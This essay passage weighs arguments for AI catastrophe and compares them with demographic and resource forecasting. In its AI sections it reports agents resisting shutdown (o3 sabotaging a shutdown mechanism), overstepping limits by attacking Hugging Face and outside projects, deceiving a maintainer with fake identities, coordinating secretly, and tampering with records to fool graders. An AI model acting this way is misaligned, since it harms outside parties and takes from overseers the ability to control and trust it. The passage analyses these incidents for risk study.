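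This is a problem when the program's confidence is unjustified. Suppose the town's program is uncertain how much residents care about housing, transport and schools, and every possibility it considers leaves out water. When residents try to switch it off, it cannot infer that they want water. If it assumes people sometimes make mistakes, it may treat the shutdown attempt as one. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2018) constructed similar examples, in which an error in the machine's model of human preferences leads it to disregard a shutdown command. Uncertainty protects people only if their true preferences are among the possibilities the machine considers, so an incomplete objective is still a problem, though a milder one.

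A machine may also avoid shutdown when it and the person see different things. Andrew Garber and colleagues (2024) found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that this can happen even if the person reasons perfectly. For example, the office program might know that the old storage is about to fail, and expect a manager who doesn't know this to reject the move.

Developers do not train today's language models to solve this game, so its guarantee does not apply to them. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs so that it could continue its task, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined a similar setup and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions stated that shutdown took priority over the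 task. This suggests that the models were trying to finish their work under conflicting instructions, rather than valuing their own survival. But a system can resist shutdown without valuing survival for its own sake, as Omohundro's chess robot would, and a person who wants to stop a system may not have time to word the instruction well.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) turned part of Omohundro's argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. A simple example is a robot that can shut down for good or stay on and then settle in one of three rooms. Its objective depends only on the final outcome. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes from best to worst, and shutdown comes first in six of them. For the other 18, the best plan starts by staying on. With 99 rooms, staying on is best for 99% of the rankings.

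Staying on comes out ahead in this count because it leads to more outcomes, whether or not the rooms are pleasant or useful. Turner and colleagues define power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from a given situation, averaged over many possible goals. They prove that when the options available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, the larger set is at least as good for most goals. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have this structure.

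Their agent plans perfectly and observes the complete state of a finite world. In the results about shutdown, it also gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later relaxed the requirement of perfect planning and showed that similar tendencies appear in any decision procedure that people can redirect toward different targets flexibly enough.

The theorems show that most goals favor avoiding shutdown, but not that training will probably produce such a goal. They take a goal, swap the values it gives to different outcomes, and count how many of the resulting goals favor each choice. Developers don't choose goals this way. They might reward a robot for stopping when someone asks, and if that training works, the robot's goal is one of the minority that favor shutdown. The share of goals that favor avoiding shutdown would be the probability of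 getting one only if training were equally likely to produce every goal counted, which nobody has shown.

### Gallow, Thorstad and Tarsney

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that a perfectly rational superintelligence has random desires about how the world turns out, then works out which choices it is more likely to make. For a single decision, he finds no general preference for survival or resources, because random desires are as likely to favor a world without the superintelligence as a world with it.

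Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards choices that leave less to chance. A guaranteed outcome may be the one the machine desires most, whereas a gamble averages good outcomes with bad ones and so is rarely the option it desires most. The second is towards keeping its present desires, as Omohundro and Bostrom expected. The third is towards choices that leave more choices open later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that these three biases only weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

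The bias towards open options restores some of what Gallow removed, since a machine that is off has no further choices. The size of the effect depends on how many outcomes each plan leaves open. Suppose a machine has 99 harmless plans, each with one possible outcome, and one plan to seize control, after which it could choose among k outcomes. If its desires are random, it prefers seizing control with probability k/(99 + k), which is about 2% if k is 2, 50% if k is 100, and 99% if k is 10,000. Gallow's modest conclusion and the stronger-sounding theorems can therefore both be right, but neither provides a real-world value for k.

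Bales and colleagues object that Gallow's results, too, rely on desires drawn at random from all possible desires. They suggest that both sides should look at the goals future systems are likely to have. Human intentions, training material and the limits of the technology will constrain those goals. These constraints might push systems away from power, but they might also push systems towards it, for example if a developer trains a system to make as much money as possible.

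In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad raises five challenges to the leading theorems. The most important is that seeking power in the mathematical sense can fall far short of causing a catastrophe. A robot that stays on for another ten minutes has kept its options open, and so has a company that saves some cash, but neither has disempowered anybody. The argument for catastrophe requires that, for most of the goals they might have, systems would pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish this.

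Nearly every business would do better with more money, but very few rob banks. Businesses face police, courts and competitors of similar strength, and their staff mostly don't want to rob banks. A reply to critics of *AI Survival Stories* makes the same point about nations, which deter one another because each can hurt the others. Deterrence would work much less well against systems vastly more powerful than people. Thorstad is right that the theorems leave a gap, but the examples that make it look wide include restraints that might be missing for such systems.

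In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power helps with a wide range of goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much. Often nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, controlling a country's ports gives more power to an agent that wants to trade, while controlling its mines gives more to one that wants metal. So if we know only that an agent seeks power, we can't predict whether it will choose the ports or the mines.

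The difficulty shrinks as an option comes closer to giving an agent total control. An agent that controls everything has both the ports and the mines, so it can do at least as well as an agent with only one of them, whatever its goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Present systems have no such chance, so their good behavior would be weak evidence about systems that do. Tarsney's conclusion also means that the argument for power-seeking is strongest if one already assumes that a system could gain that much power, which is one of the main points in dispute.

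### Gowers on whether AI has wants

All of this assumes that an AI system has goals and acts on them. The mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers used to think this assumption was the weak point. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls that his main argument in a January 2025 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now regards his old arguments as the kind people think of when they first consider the subject, and which have well-known replies.

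Gowers changed his mind partly by defining the word "want." Cheung reports in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* that Gowers uses it for "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims" that a system has because of its training, leaving aside whether the system feels any urge. People use the word this way when they say a cat scratching at the door wants to come in, without deciding what the cat feels. Gowers then asks whether AI has wants, whether it would want to kill people, and whether it would be able to. He puts the probability that it has wants at "basically 100%."

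The definition makes that first step easy, since even a chess program behaves as if it aims to win, but it doesn't help with the later steps. The risk of catastrophe depends on how lasting and wide-ranging a system's aims are, and whether it would act on them against the people in charge of it.

Consciousness is a separate matter, as Russell also stressed. VanRullen (2025) argues in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* that people link consciousness to existential risk because they confuse it with intelligence.

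*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) argues that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, do have purposes, but that these come from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. This distinction may matter a great deal for the ethics of how people treat AI, but it matters less for the danger of a misspecified objective, which is a purpose that comes from outside.

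A better reason for doubt is Eric Drexler's argument that people can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. But goals are useful for long and complicated tasks, so designers may add them deliberately, or training may produce them anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes how training could do this. Training on coding, hacking and games rewards success, so a model may come to aim at completing its current task, repeating the kinds of action that worked before, and gaining generally useful abilities. Only the last of these aims looks much like Omohundro's drives.

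### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, AI agents in a routine cybersecurity test at AISI acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to measure everything they could do. It had also misconfigured the tasks, which had no apparent solution. According to Cyber Daily, AISI believes this pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive attempts. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction.

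AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. The institute then identified 19 instances of unsanctioned action by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious instance, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that the agent also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

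Out-Law reports that the attacks were "unprompted." According to Cyber Daily, AISI saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" in the agent's activity and had not anticipated their extent and severity. In October 2026, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack on the software project.

The maintainer was in effect a human check, and the agent tried to get past it by deception. The argument for catastrophe depends on similar behavior on a larger scale. But the agent was trying to get its code accepted for a task, not to protect its objective from AISI or gain lasting power. The test conditions were also unusual, so the 19 instances don't show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

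### The Hugging Face intrusion

Earlier the same month, a much larger group of agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a particular weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do, but it intended them to work alone and without internet access.

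Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, covers the period up to July 13. It reports about 1,200 agents on the shared message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

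Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained each code. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. By July 19, agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports that this did not affect its products or its customers' data.

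The incident is the best evidence so far that instrumental goals can appear in practice. Nobody asked for a message board, stolen credentials or access to another company's computers. OpenAI writes that some agents stopped considering what would help their own task and pursued things that might be "instrumentally useful to the collective." Gowers thinks this and similar incidents show beyond reasonable doubt that AI can have the general kind of wants that people had worried about.

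The agents were instructed to use only the intended weakness, and many recognized that attacking an outside company was out of bounds. One paused over this, then continued when another agent posted "GO," as if that were permission. Others refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. The instructions make it hard to accept the view of one person quoted in Scientific American, who said the agent had not gone rogue because "it was asked to do something, and it did it," by cheating.

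Self-preservation, the most famous instrumental goal, explains the events poorly. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own task, and some crashed or ended their own runs to give the others information. An agent that treated its own survival as essential would not have done this. The survival of the group as a whole is also a weak explanation, because the group was disorganized. Its members blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

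The agents also interfered with oversight. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents whose records they examined showed interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. As far as the investigators could tell from the agents' reasoning, the agents always aimed to fool the automated grader, not people, but the tampering could still have misled a person who relied on the records.

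OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, staff unintentionally erased the board when they rebuilt the affected system after an outage, but the people in charge did not understand what the board had been for. Agents had set up a new one by July 8. The agents could keep going for those weeks without overpowering anybody because nobody who understood the problem was trying to stop them. OpenAI believes that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

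Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the test runs and locked away the research model's weights, and its account describes no attempt by the agents to prevent this. It also found that the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions could make such attacks more than 100 times less likely. Both facts count against the idea that present systems are beyond correction, but they don't show what a more capable system would do if it expected a shutdown and could prevent it. Wijk and colleagues also did not investigate whether these agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

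The investigation depended heavily on AI. The records were too long for three people to read in six days on site, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze most of them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it made several mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have noticed them.

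## How population and resource risks are given numbers

Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face show that AI systems can behave in ways the argument predicts, but nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe from a handful of incidents. Demographers have much more to work with. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% probability that the world's population will peak before 2100, based on censuses, bookkeeping and a statistical model whose code anyone can download.

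A population peak is not a catastrophe. Forecasters have been fairly good at projecting population and resource trends, but much worse at predicting the disasters that might follow.

### Counting people forward

A country's population changes only through births, deaths and migration:

P(t+1) = P(t) + B − D + M

A country's population changes from one year to the next according to P(t+1) = P(t) + B − D + M, where P(t) is the population at the start of year t, B and D are the year's births and deaths, and M is immigrants minus emigrants. The cohort-component method applies this equation separately to each sex and each year of age. Suppose a country has 100,000 women aged 30. If 99.9% of them survive the year and 400 more women of that age arrive than leave, there will be 100,300 women aged 31 a year later. If there are 10 births for every 100 women aged 30, these women also add about 10,000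 newborns. The demographer does this for every age, then repeats the calculation for the next year.

The equation is true by definition, but the future rates of birth, death and migration that go into it are guesses. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, call specifying them "the hard part."

The most important rate is total fertility, the number of children an average woman would have over her life at today's birth rates. In countries where few people die young, a generation replaces itself if total fertility is about 2.1. If fertility stays at 1.4 and nobody migrates, each generation is 1.4/2.1, or two-thirds, the size of the last. A generation of 1,000 is followed by generations of 667, 444 and 296. The fall from 1,000 to 296 takes roughly 90 years if women have their children at about 30.

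The total population falls more slowly than the size of each generation, because several generations are alive at once. South Korea's fertility was below 0.75 children per woman in 2024. At that rate, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the last. Yet the UN projects that the population will fall from 52 million in 2026 to 22 million in 2100, or 42% of today's level, according to Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink* (2026). This is partly because many people now alive will live for decades, and partly because the UN expects fertility to recover a little.

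The same delay keeps a young population growing for a few decades after fertility falls to the replacement level, as its girls grow up and have children. The United Nations attributes 79% of the world's expected growth up to 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to today's age structure.

### Where the 80% comes from

For decades the UN published a medium population projection with high and low variants, which assumed half a child more or less per woman. Nobody could say how likely the population was to stay between them. Raftery and colleagues developed a model to estimate that probability, and the UN now uses an updated version.

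The model relies on a pattern that nearly every country has followed. Fertility starts high, typically at four to eight children per woman, then falls slowly, then faster, and then slowly again as it nears two. The model gives each country its own curve for how fast fertility should fall at each level. In 2014 most countries had at most 12 data points, one for every five years, which were too few to estimate the curve's five parameters reliably from a country's own record. The model therefore treats each country's parameters as draws from a worldwide distribution, and estimates the country curves and that distribution together. A country early in its decline gets a curve close to the world's typical one, while a country with a long record gets a curve that depends mostly on its own history. Statisticians call this a Bayesian hierarchical model, where "Bayesian" means that it starts with a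 range of plausible values and uses data to narrow them.

Once the decline is over, a simpler equation takes fertility from one five-year period to the next:

f(next) = μ + ρ(f(now) − μ) + random error

Here μ is the level that fertility approaches in the long run, and ρ determines how slowly it gets there. Raftery and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.89 and at first set μ to 2.1 for every country. Without random errors, a country's fertility would then rise from 1.3 to 1.85 in 50 years. If μ were 1.5, it would reach only 1.44.

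Stuart Basten, David Coleman and Baochang Gu objected to setting μ at 2.1. They argued that this value was based largely on European experience and that nothing suggested a similar recovery in fertility in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong or Singapore. When Raftery and colleagues estimated a separate μ for each country from the data, Singapore's was 1.5. The UN's current model also estimates μ separately for each country, using 39 countries and areas where fertility has risen again after falling below two. Their average fertility in 2100 is projected to be 1.62, according to the United Nations' methodology report (2024).

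The UN simulates thousands of possible futures, as weather forecasters do, and calculates the population in each. Its central estimate for 2100 is 10.2 billion people, and 95% of the simulations fall between 9.0 and 11.4 billion. The population peaks before the end of the century in 80% of all the simulations.

Raftery and colleagues also tested the method by fitting it to data from 1950 to 1990, projecting the next 20 years for 159 countries, and comparing the projections with what happened. The projections were reasonably accurate, and about the right share of outcomes fell inside the projected ranges. But projecting 20 years ahead is much easier than projecting 76, and the test left out 38 countries with widespread HIV epidemics, where death rates had followed a very different course.

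### How wrong the projections have been

The UN has published 28 sets of population estimates and projections since 1951, so its record is easy to check. In 1968 it projected 5.44 billion people for 1990, and the actual number was about 5.3 billion, according to the campaign group Population Matters in *Reproductive Rights and Global Population Projections*. That is an error of less than 3%. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) found an error of 4% in a world projection made 40 years earlier. But Our World in Data notes that projections from the 1950s were often off by more than 10%.

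World totals make past population forecasts look more accurate than they were, because an overestimate for one country can cancel an underestimate for another. The National Research Council found larger errors for single countries and age groups. Keilman (1998) concluded that older forecasts for industrialized countries had been useful up to perhaps 10 to 15 years ahead. Studies of a few countries found that more sophisticated methods had done little to improve accuracy.

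UN population projections have been both too low and too high. The Overpopulation Project, an advocacy group, points out that the world had 253 million more people in mid-2022 than the UN had projected in 2000, an error of about 3%. Recent fertility projections, however, have often been too high. Do the Math's *whiff after whiff* (2024) compares successive UN projections with later data. South Korea's fertility fell from 1.22 to 0.91 between 2010 and 2019. The United Arab Emirates' fell by a quarter over the same years and is already below the level the UN projected for 2040 in its projections from 2010 through 2017.

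Surprises like these raised the UN's probability of a population peak this century from about 30% to 80% in a decade, while its projected population for 2100 fell by just 6%. Both the earlier and later projections are nearly flat by 2100, so a small change in fertility can decide whether the peak comes before or after that year. The probability of crossing a threshold can therefore be very unstable even when the underlying projection is fairly steady.

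The projected population peak may soon move again. In August 2026 the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻) reported on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect the population to peak in 2056 at about 9 billion. The UN's central estimate is a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the UN considers a peak before the mid-2060s unlikely. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think world fertility may already have fallen below replacement in 2026, whereas the UN did not expect it to reach 2.1 births per woman until the late 2040s.

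AEI, an American think tank, attributes part of the gap to the UN's assumption that fertility will rebound in countries whose populations have peaked. IntelliNews reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that South Korea's rate has now risen twice. This is a little evidence for a rebound, but the rate is still far below replacement.

The UN's 95% range therefore covers uncertainty within its own model, but not the chance that the model is wrong. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which bases its fertility projections on education and access to contraception, projected 8.8 billion people for 2100, outside the UN's range. But the two groups' central projections differ by only about 14%, while some well-informed people's probabilities of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred.

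None of these figures is a probability of harm. A population can shrink by a tenth because people have fewer children, without anybody dying early. Someone who thinks falling fertility is a greater danger than AI needs a separate argument about what harm a smaller, older population would suffer.

### Dividing a stock by its use

The simplest estimate for a resource divides the known stock by yearly use. A country that has 500 million tons of an ore and uses 10 million tons a year has enough for 50 years. If use grows, the stock runs out sooner. For a stock worth R years of present use and a yearly growth rate g, the time until it runs out is

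T = ln(1 + gR) / ln(1 + g)

With R = 50 and g = 0.03, T is about 31 years.

| Yearly change in use | Stock worth 50 years of present use | Stock worth 100 years of present use |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% | 31 years | 47 years |
| Stays the same | 50 years | 100 years |
| Falls 1% | 69 years | never runs out |
| Falls 2% | never runs out | never runs out |

If use grows by 3% a year, doubling the estimated stock adds only 16 years of supply. But if use falls by 2% a year, even the smaller stock never runs out, because all future use totals at most 50 times this year's. The growth rate can therefore matter more than the size of the stock, and it depends on prices, substitutes and government policy, which geologists can't measure.

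The stock is also less fixed than it looks. "Reserves" normally means the amount that companies have found and can extract at a profit with present methods, so reserves grow when prices rise or drilling improves, even though the amount in the ground stays the same. In BP's historical statistics, the world's oil reserves in 1980 would have lasted about 30 years at that year's rate of use. By 2020 people had burned roughly another trillion barrels, and the remaining reserves would have lasted about 50 years at the 2020 rate. Some of that increase is doubtful, since several oil-exporting countries sharply raised their reported reserves in the 1980s. Still, it would have been badly wrong to treat the 30-year figure as the time left before oil ran out.

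### Hubbert's curve

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, used the size of the stock to predict when production would peak rather than when the last barrel would be gone. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), he reasoned that a country's oil production starts at zero, must eventually return to zero, and cannot add up to more than the total amount people can recover. Analysts usually write his curve as

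production = kQ(1 − Q/U)

where Q is the amount produced so far, U is the total that people will ever recover, and k is the growth rate at the very beginning. Production is highest when Q is half of U.

Hubbert calculated that US oil production would peak around 1965 if recoverable oil totaled 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it totaled 200 billion. A third more oil delayed the peak by only about five years because production was growing so fast. US production did peak in 1970, then declined for most of the next four decades.

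Hubbert's forecast was impressive, but it later failed. Companies learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 US production passed its 1970 record. His U depended on technology as well as geology.

Hubbert's forecast for the world did worse. He expected production to peak at about 12.5 billion barrels a year around 2000, but by then it was more than twice that and still rising. In 1998 the petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère expected the production of conventional oil to start declining before 2010. Kenneth Deffeyes, a former colleague of Hubbert's, predicted that world production would peak on Thanksgiving 2005. Production of conventional crude more or less leveled off in the mid-2000s, so these later forecasts had some basis. But other kinds of oil kept the total growing, and the permanent shortage that many peak-oil writers feared did not arrive.

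### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

Hubbert's curve treats oil in isolation. World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, links population, industry, food, pollution and resources. Meadows, Randers and Meadows explain in a synopsis of the book's 30-year update that the model uses system dynamics, a way of simulating quantities that affect one another, often after a delay.

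In the model's standard run, industry grows and uses up the resources that are easiest to extract. Extracting the rest takes more and more machinery, which leaves less investment for factories and farms. Industrial output falls, followed by food and health care, and death rates rise until the population shrinks. An article on the website Resilience dates the fall in industrial output to the mid-2020s and the fall in population to the mid-2030s. The book presents different scenarios based on different assumptions, without attaching probabilities to them.

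Several researchers have compared the scenarios with later data. Graham Turner found the closest match with one that ends in collapse. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios and found that growth stopped within about a decade in the two that fit best. One of these ended in collapse, while in the other new technology kept the decline moderate. The scenarios had hardly separated by 2020, so decades of good fit are weak evidence of which one will happen.

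Others have adjusted the model itself. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, calibrated a later version to data from 1995 to 2012. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, changed its parameters step by step to match the data better. In their version, overshoot and collapse still occur in the coming decade, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. The largest changes were to how long industrial equipment lasts, how long pollution takes to have an effect, and how long it takes to develop land for cities and industry.

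The recalibration makes World3's standard run harder to dismiss as a product of outdated inputs. But its data come from a period of growth, while the collapse depends on equations for what happens when growth ends, and nobody has global data on that. A peak in world population in 2056 would not confirm the standard run either, because demographers expect a peak as people have fewer children, whereas the population in the standard run falls because more people die.

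### Ehrlich's famines and Simon's bet

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted a catastrophe directly from a population trend. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He was right that the population would keep growing quickly, and the UN's projection from the same year was close. Famines killed millions of people in the 1970s, in Bangladesh and Cambodia among other places, but nowhere near hundreds of millions. Between the early 1960s and 1990, farmers roughly doubled the average cereal harvest per hectare.

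Ehrlich's forecast also relied on the claim that food production could not keep up, which no bookkeeping equation supported. The number of 20-year-olds in 1988 depended mostly on births that had already happened by 1968, while the 1988 harvest depended on seeds, fertilizer and irrigation that farmers did not yet have.

The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would generally make raw materials cheaper, and in 1980 he and Ehrlich bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay them any increase in the basket's inflation-adjusted price by 1990, and they would pay him any decrease. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket lost more than half its value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for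 $576.07.

Simon was also lucky with the dates. Metal prices swing widely, and the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found that Ehrlich would have won the bet in more than half of the other ten-year periods they tested since 1900. Winning would not have shown that Ehrlich was right about famine, since people can pay more for tin without going hungry. But the bet was a fair test of a price forecast. Like the UN's projections, it named a quantity and a date in advance, so the two men could not argue afterwards about who had won.

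### Why these numbers are possible

Population is easier to forecast than most things because demographers start from a measured population. The UN's 2024 estimates draw on 1,910 censuses, 3,189 surveys, and birth and death records from 169 countries. Analysts can find mistakes by checking these figures against each other. If a census finds more 40-year-olds than earlier births, deaths and migration allow, at least one of the figures is wrong, and the UN's analysts revise it. They can also check migration, because the world's immigrants and emigrants must be equal in number. Oil companies have a weaker check of this kind, since a field cannot produce more oil than it contains, but nobody can directly count how much is underground.

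Population is also easier to forecast because it changes slowly. Everyone who will be 30 or older in 2056 is already alive, so a forecaster can get future birth rates badly wrong and still be nearly right about the number of adults. The UN says that population is far more predictable than technology, at least in the short and medium term. Oil forecasts depend on technology as well as geology. Oil-bearing rock changes over millions of years, but shale drilling reversed a 40-year decline in US oil production in about ten years.

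Demographers can also compare a country whose fertility has just begun to fall with dozens that went through the same decline earlier, and geologists can judge a new oil field by hundreds of old ones. World3 simulates a single world that has never collapsed, so its builders had no such cases to learn from, and the same is true of anyone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Finally, people can check these forecasts against what happens and revise them while the revision is still useful. The UN normally publishes new projections every two years, and each edition shows where the last one was wrong. China and other countries had fewer births than the UN had expected, and within a decade it raised its probability of a population peak this century from 30% to 80%. It made that change some sixty years before the peak it now projects.

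## Why those methods do not carry over to AI

A forecaster using the same method for an AI catastrophe as for a population peak would start by counting past cases. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so the count is zero. That still provides some information, and statisticians have a standard way to use it.

### Eighty years without a catastrophe

Suppose that a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. This chance falls below 5% once p is larger than about

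3/n

so statisticians treat 3/n as a 95% upper limit on p. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. People who monitor drug safety use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody has seen yet, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial had a stroke, the upper limit on the risk of one is 1 in 1,000.

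People have used electronic computers for about 80 years without an AI catastrophe, so the same rule gives an upper limit of just under 4% on the yearly risk. That limit is too loose to be useful, because a risk of 3.7% a year adds up to about 60% over 25 years and 94% by 2100. That record is therefore compatible with nearly every P(doom) anyone has given.

The limit isn't an estimate, either. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that when an event has never happened, its estimated probability depends heavily on what people believed beforehand. In a common Bayesian model, the probability of the event in the next trial is

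a / (a + b + n)

where the starting belief counts as a events in a + b imaginary trials. One popular "neutral" choice sets a and b to 1, which gives 1.2% for an AI catastrophe next year. Another sets both to 0.5 and gives 0.6%. Somebody who started at 1 in 1,000, with a conviction worth ten years of data, would now be at about 1 in 9,000. All three accept the same 80 years of evidence, and the highest answer is about 100 times the lowest. Winkler and colleagues advise people to put everything they know into the starting belief, but for AI the starting belief is what people disagree about.

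The years are also too different to count as repeated trials. No computer in 1955 could have disempowered anybody, so including that year is like adding people who took a sugar pill to a drug's safety record. If only the three years with AI agents that can act on real computer systems count, the 95% limit is 63% a year.

Growth in the use of AI agents makes the clean record even weaker evidence. If the amount of work people give to agents doubles every year, next year will contain about as many trials as all earlier years combined. Under the rule, the clean record is then consistent with a 95% chance of catastrophe next year. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but a lower estimate has to rest on something other than that record.

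### Two hundred thousand years of survival

The same reasoning gives a strong result when the record is long enough. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used it to put an upper limit on the yearly probability that natural causes will wipe out humanity. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. Using the two million years that the genus *Homo* has survived lowers the one-in-ten limit to 1 in 870,000.

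Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that humanity's long past is evidence against a high extinction rate, even though anybody who asks this question belongs to a species that survived, however dangerous its past was. If the rate were high, most species that survived long enough to study their own history would have reached that point unusually early, and would look back on a short past. In the simplest of their models, correcting for this effect changes the limit only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The correction would be severe if developing science always took close to 200,000 years, but they find that implausible because some human communities made art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before others did. The limits also fit the fossil record of other mammals and of other human species.

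These limits do not cover AI, because they apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. A newer danger, such as nuclear war, could exceed them. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the 1-in-14,000 limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, but they admit that estimating human-made risks is far more speculative.

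### Extrapolating from small events to large ones

Scientists have decent estimates of how often an asteroid would cause a global catastrophe, even though nobody has seen one do so. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the method in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts that nobody has observed. An asteroid at least 1 km wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km wide about once in 6 million. Data from nuclear weapons tests help scientists work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide.

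Extrapolating from small asteroid impacts to large ones works because both obey the same physics. AI failures don't scale up in the same way. An AI taking control of a country would differ in kind from o3 disabling a timer to make its program look fast. It would require abilities and access that o3 did not have, and a long series of failures by the people in charge.

Extrapolation is risky even for disasters with a long history. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected death tolls for wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters. Eleven events since 1500 each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Above that size, events that kill ten times as many people are about a tenth as frequent, so the rate of events that kill a tenth of humanity is about 0.2%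 a year.

If the same curve extended to the death of everyone, the probability of extinction would be 0.02% a year. At that rate, humanity would have died out about 40 times in the last 200,000 years. Events that killed 0.1% of humanity were also less than half as common as the curve implies.

Other curves give very different answers. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fitted 111 types of distribution to deaths in past wars and found astronomically low yearly probabilities that a war would cause extinction. Wars are only one of Steinhardt's categories, but that can't explain most of the gap. The results differ mainly because nobody has data on events that large, so the estimates depend on the shape of the curve.

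### Which past events resemble AI?

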